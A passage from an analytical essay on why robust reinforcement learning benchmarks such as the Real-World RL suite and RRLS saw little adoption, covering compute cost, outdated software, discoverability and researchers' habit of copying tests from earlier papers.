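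The claim is also more accurate if "standardized" means that most researchers use the same test. By that definition, the field had no standard in 2024 or 2025, although it had a suite. But publishing a new suite doesn't by itself create a standard, and leaving out the earlier one makes it harder to ask why researchers hadn't adopted it. Researchers presenting a new benchmark also have an incentive to describe the gap as wide, because reviewers will ask what the benchmark adds.

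By October 2026 the complaint had shifted to robust algorithms, which Chen and colleagues say are still hard to reuse and compare. They acknowledge the three earlier suites but say these mainly supply tasks and perturbations. They describe RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium as closely related robust RL benchmarks, but list the Real-World RL suite separately, among benchmarks for "related settings".

### What researchers do instead

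In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) tried to make a trained controller more robust without retraining it. Their method plans ahead at every step with a learned model of the task. It shifts each predicted state slightly in the direction that appears worst for the controller, then searches for actions that still work. They compared this with the same controller without the planning.

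For the one-legged hopper, they followed Pinto and colleagues' 2017 paper on RARL and changed the torso mass and the floor friction. They say this choice avoids cherry-picking quantities that favor their method. The planning reduced the loss of return in every test, including those that changed two quantities at once.

RRLS provides a ready-made hopper test that varies exactly these two quantities. Its default grid would also have given Herremans and colleagues fixed limits and spacing, so they would have had fewer choices to defend. But every torso in that test is lighter than the hopper's normal one. Testing a controller around the normal weight would require changing the range, and the result would then no longer be comparable with others on RRLS.

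Copying an older paper guards against cherry-picking only on the tasks that paper used. Herremans and colleagues tested two robots, and the second, an arm that reaches for a target, wasn't among Pinto and colleagues' tasks. Herremans and colleagues therefore chose for themselves to vary the arm's joint damping and gear ratio.

Wu and colleagues also reused an earlier test when they evaluated UACER in 2025, following the configuration of QARL, a competing method. Their four tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, which the Real-World RL suite extends. The Real-World RL suite includes only two of their robots, the cart-pole and the walker, so they would have needed another source for the hopper and the cheetah.

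When researchers copy tests from different papers, the literature divides into groups of papers that share the same tests. Two papers are too few to show how common this is. To find out, someone could take every robust reinforcement learning paper from one year's main conferences and record whether each test came from a suite, from an earlier paper or from the authors themselves.

### Why uptake has been low

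Researchers seldom explain why they didn't use a benchmark, but there are two partial exceptions. *AlphaStar Unplugged* criticizes the Real-World RL suite's offline data as small-scale and artificial. Gu and colleagues describe RRLS as too narrow because it has six tasks and changes only the environment. The evidence for the other explanations is indirect.

I think the best explanation is that the Easy, Medium and Hard tests don't suit the way researchers usually test robust methods. Queeney and Benosman, Wu and colleagues, and Herremans and colleagues all trained a controller first and then tested it under changed physics. Researchers can't do this with the published levels because even Easy adds ten dummy values to the observation, and a network trained on the ordinary task can't accept the longer input. They could remove the dummy values, but that would be a different test with no published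 baselines. Hubert and colleagues didn't have this problem because they were testing how well an algorithm learns.

The suite's age is another plausible reason. Its example agent that uses the PPO algorithm needs TensorFlow 1.15, a 2019 version of the machine-learning library that doesn't run on current versions of Python. The examples also look for a MuJoCo licence key, which dates from when users had to buy the simulator. These requirements would put off someone who wanted to try the suite briefly. However, the other examples don't need the old TensorFlow, and Queeney and Benosman ran the suite's tasks more than two years after its last update. Old software also can't explain why so few outside groups used the suite in 2020 and 2021, when it was new.

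Some researchers may have avoided the suite because it is difficult, though this is mostly a guess, since no author gives that reason. D4PG and DMPO scored so low at Medium and Hard that the two levels were difficult to tell apart, and a new method that raises a baseline score from 60 to 80 isn't an impressive result. But low baselines can also attract researchers, because they leave a lot of room for improvement. Sampled MuZero's results show that a better algorithm could make progress even at Hard.

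Cost has probably mattered more than difficulty. Repeating the combined tests for one algorithm takes four tasks, three levels and five runs of 30,000 episodes. With 1,000 steps per episode, that is

$$4 \times 3 \times 5 \times 30{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 1.8 \text{ billion steps}.$$

The published RRLS experiments needed 250 million training steps per algorithm, about a seventh as many as the larger test, and Zouitine and colleagues ran them on a desktop computer with one graphics card. DeepMind easily had the computing resources for the larger test, but many university groups did not. This is consistent with who reported results on the levels, though one paper is too few to establish a pattern.

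The Real-World RL suite also lacks an up-to-date list of the best scores. Google Research's instructions refer readers to a paper for the best results, but they have not been updated since August 2020, before Sampled MuZero's scores appeared in April 2021. A researcher who wants to claim the best result has to search for competing scores, though plenty of benchmarks have succeeded with results scattered across papers. A leaderboard would probably help only after several groups had started to report results on the same test.

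Some researchers have moved to parallel simulators such as Isaac Lab. Chen et al. support Isaac Lab, but most of their perturbation configurations use conventional tasks. Wu et al. and Herremans et al. also stayed with small MuJoCo robots. The change of simulator therefore can't explain why these groups didn't use the older suites.

Researchers who train robot arms from camera images have their own benchmarks. Chen and colleagues cite The Colosseum, a 2024 benchmark for generalization in robotic manipulation, and LIBERO-Plus, a 2025 analysis of the robustness of vision-language-action models. For these controllers, new objects, viewpoints, layouts and instructions matter at least as much as a heavier torso. The Real-World RL suite has one manipulation environment, which Google Research describes as less tested, and RRLS has none. The newer benchmarks have probably attracted researchers who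 might otherwise have extended the older suites, but they don't explain the low uptake between 2020 and 2023, before they were released.

A simpler possibility is that people didn't find the Real-World RL suite. The title of its main paper, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, doesn't contain the words "robust", "benchmark" or "suite", so someone searching for a robust reinforcement learning benchmark could easily miss it. This would also explain why two groups that reviewed dozens of benchmarks left the suite out, though there is no direct evidence that this is what happened.

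### Influence without adoption

Counting repeated tests may be too strict a measure, because researchers can learn from a suite without running it. For example, the 2022 survey of offline learning identifies the Real-World RL suite as the only current benchmark with environments that change over time, and points out this gap in the others. Chen and colleagues cite the suite when explaining why sensor faults and delays belong in a robustness test. RRLS based its ranges on M2TD3 and RARL.

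By this measure the suites have had more influence than the short list of users suggests. RobustRLlib might well have included delays without the Real-World RL suite, since Chen and colleagues also cite robotics work on them. But the earlier suite had already shown how to define delays and how much harm they do, and engineers who use RobustRLlib benefit from that work even if they have never heard of the suite.

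This kind of influence improves later tests but doesn't make their results comparable. Better-chosen delays in a new suite don't show whether a 2026 algorithm beats Sampled MuZero at the Medium level, because nobody has run both on the same test. The closest thing to a shared test may be Pinto and colleagues' choice of torso mass and friction, which researchers were still copying nine years later. It has no package to install and no maintainer, but it takes a few lines of code, works with any finished controller and is familiar to reviewers.
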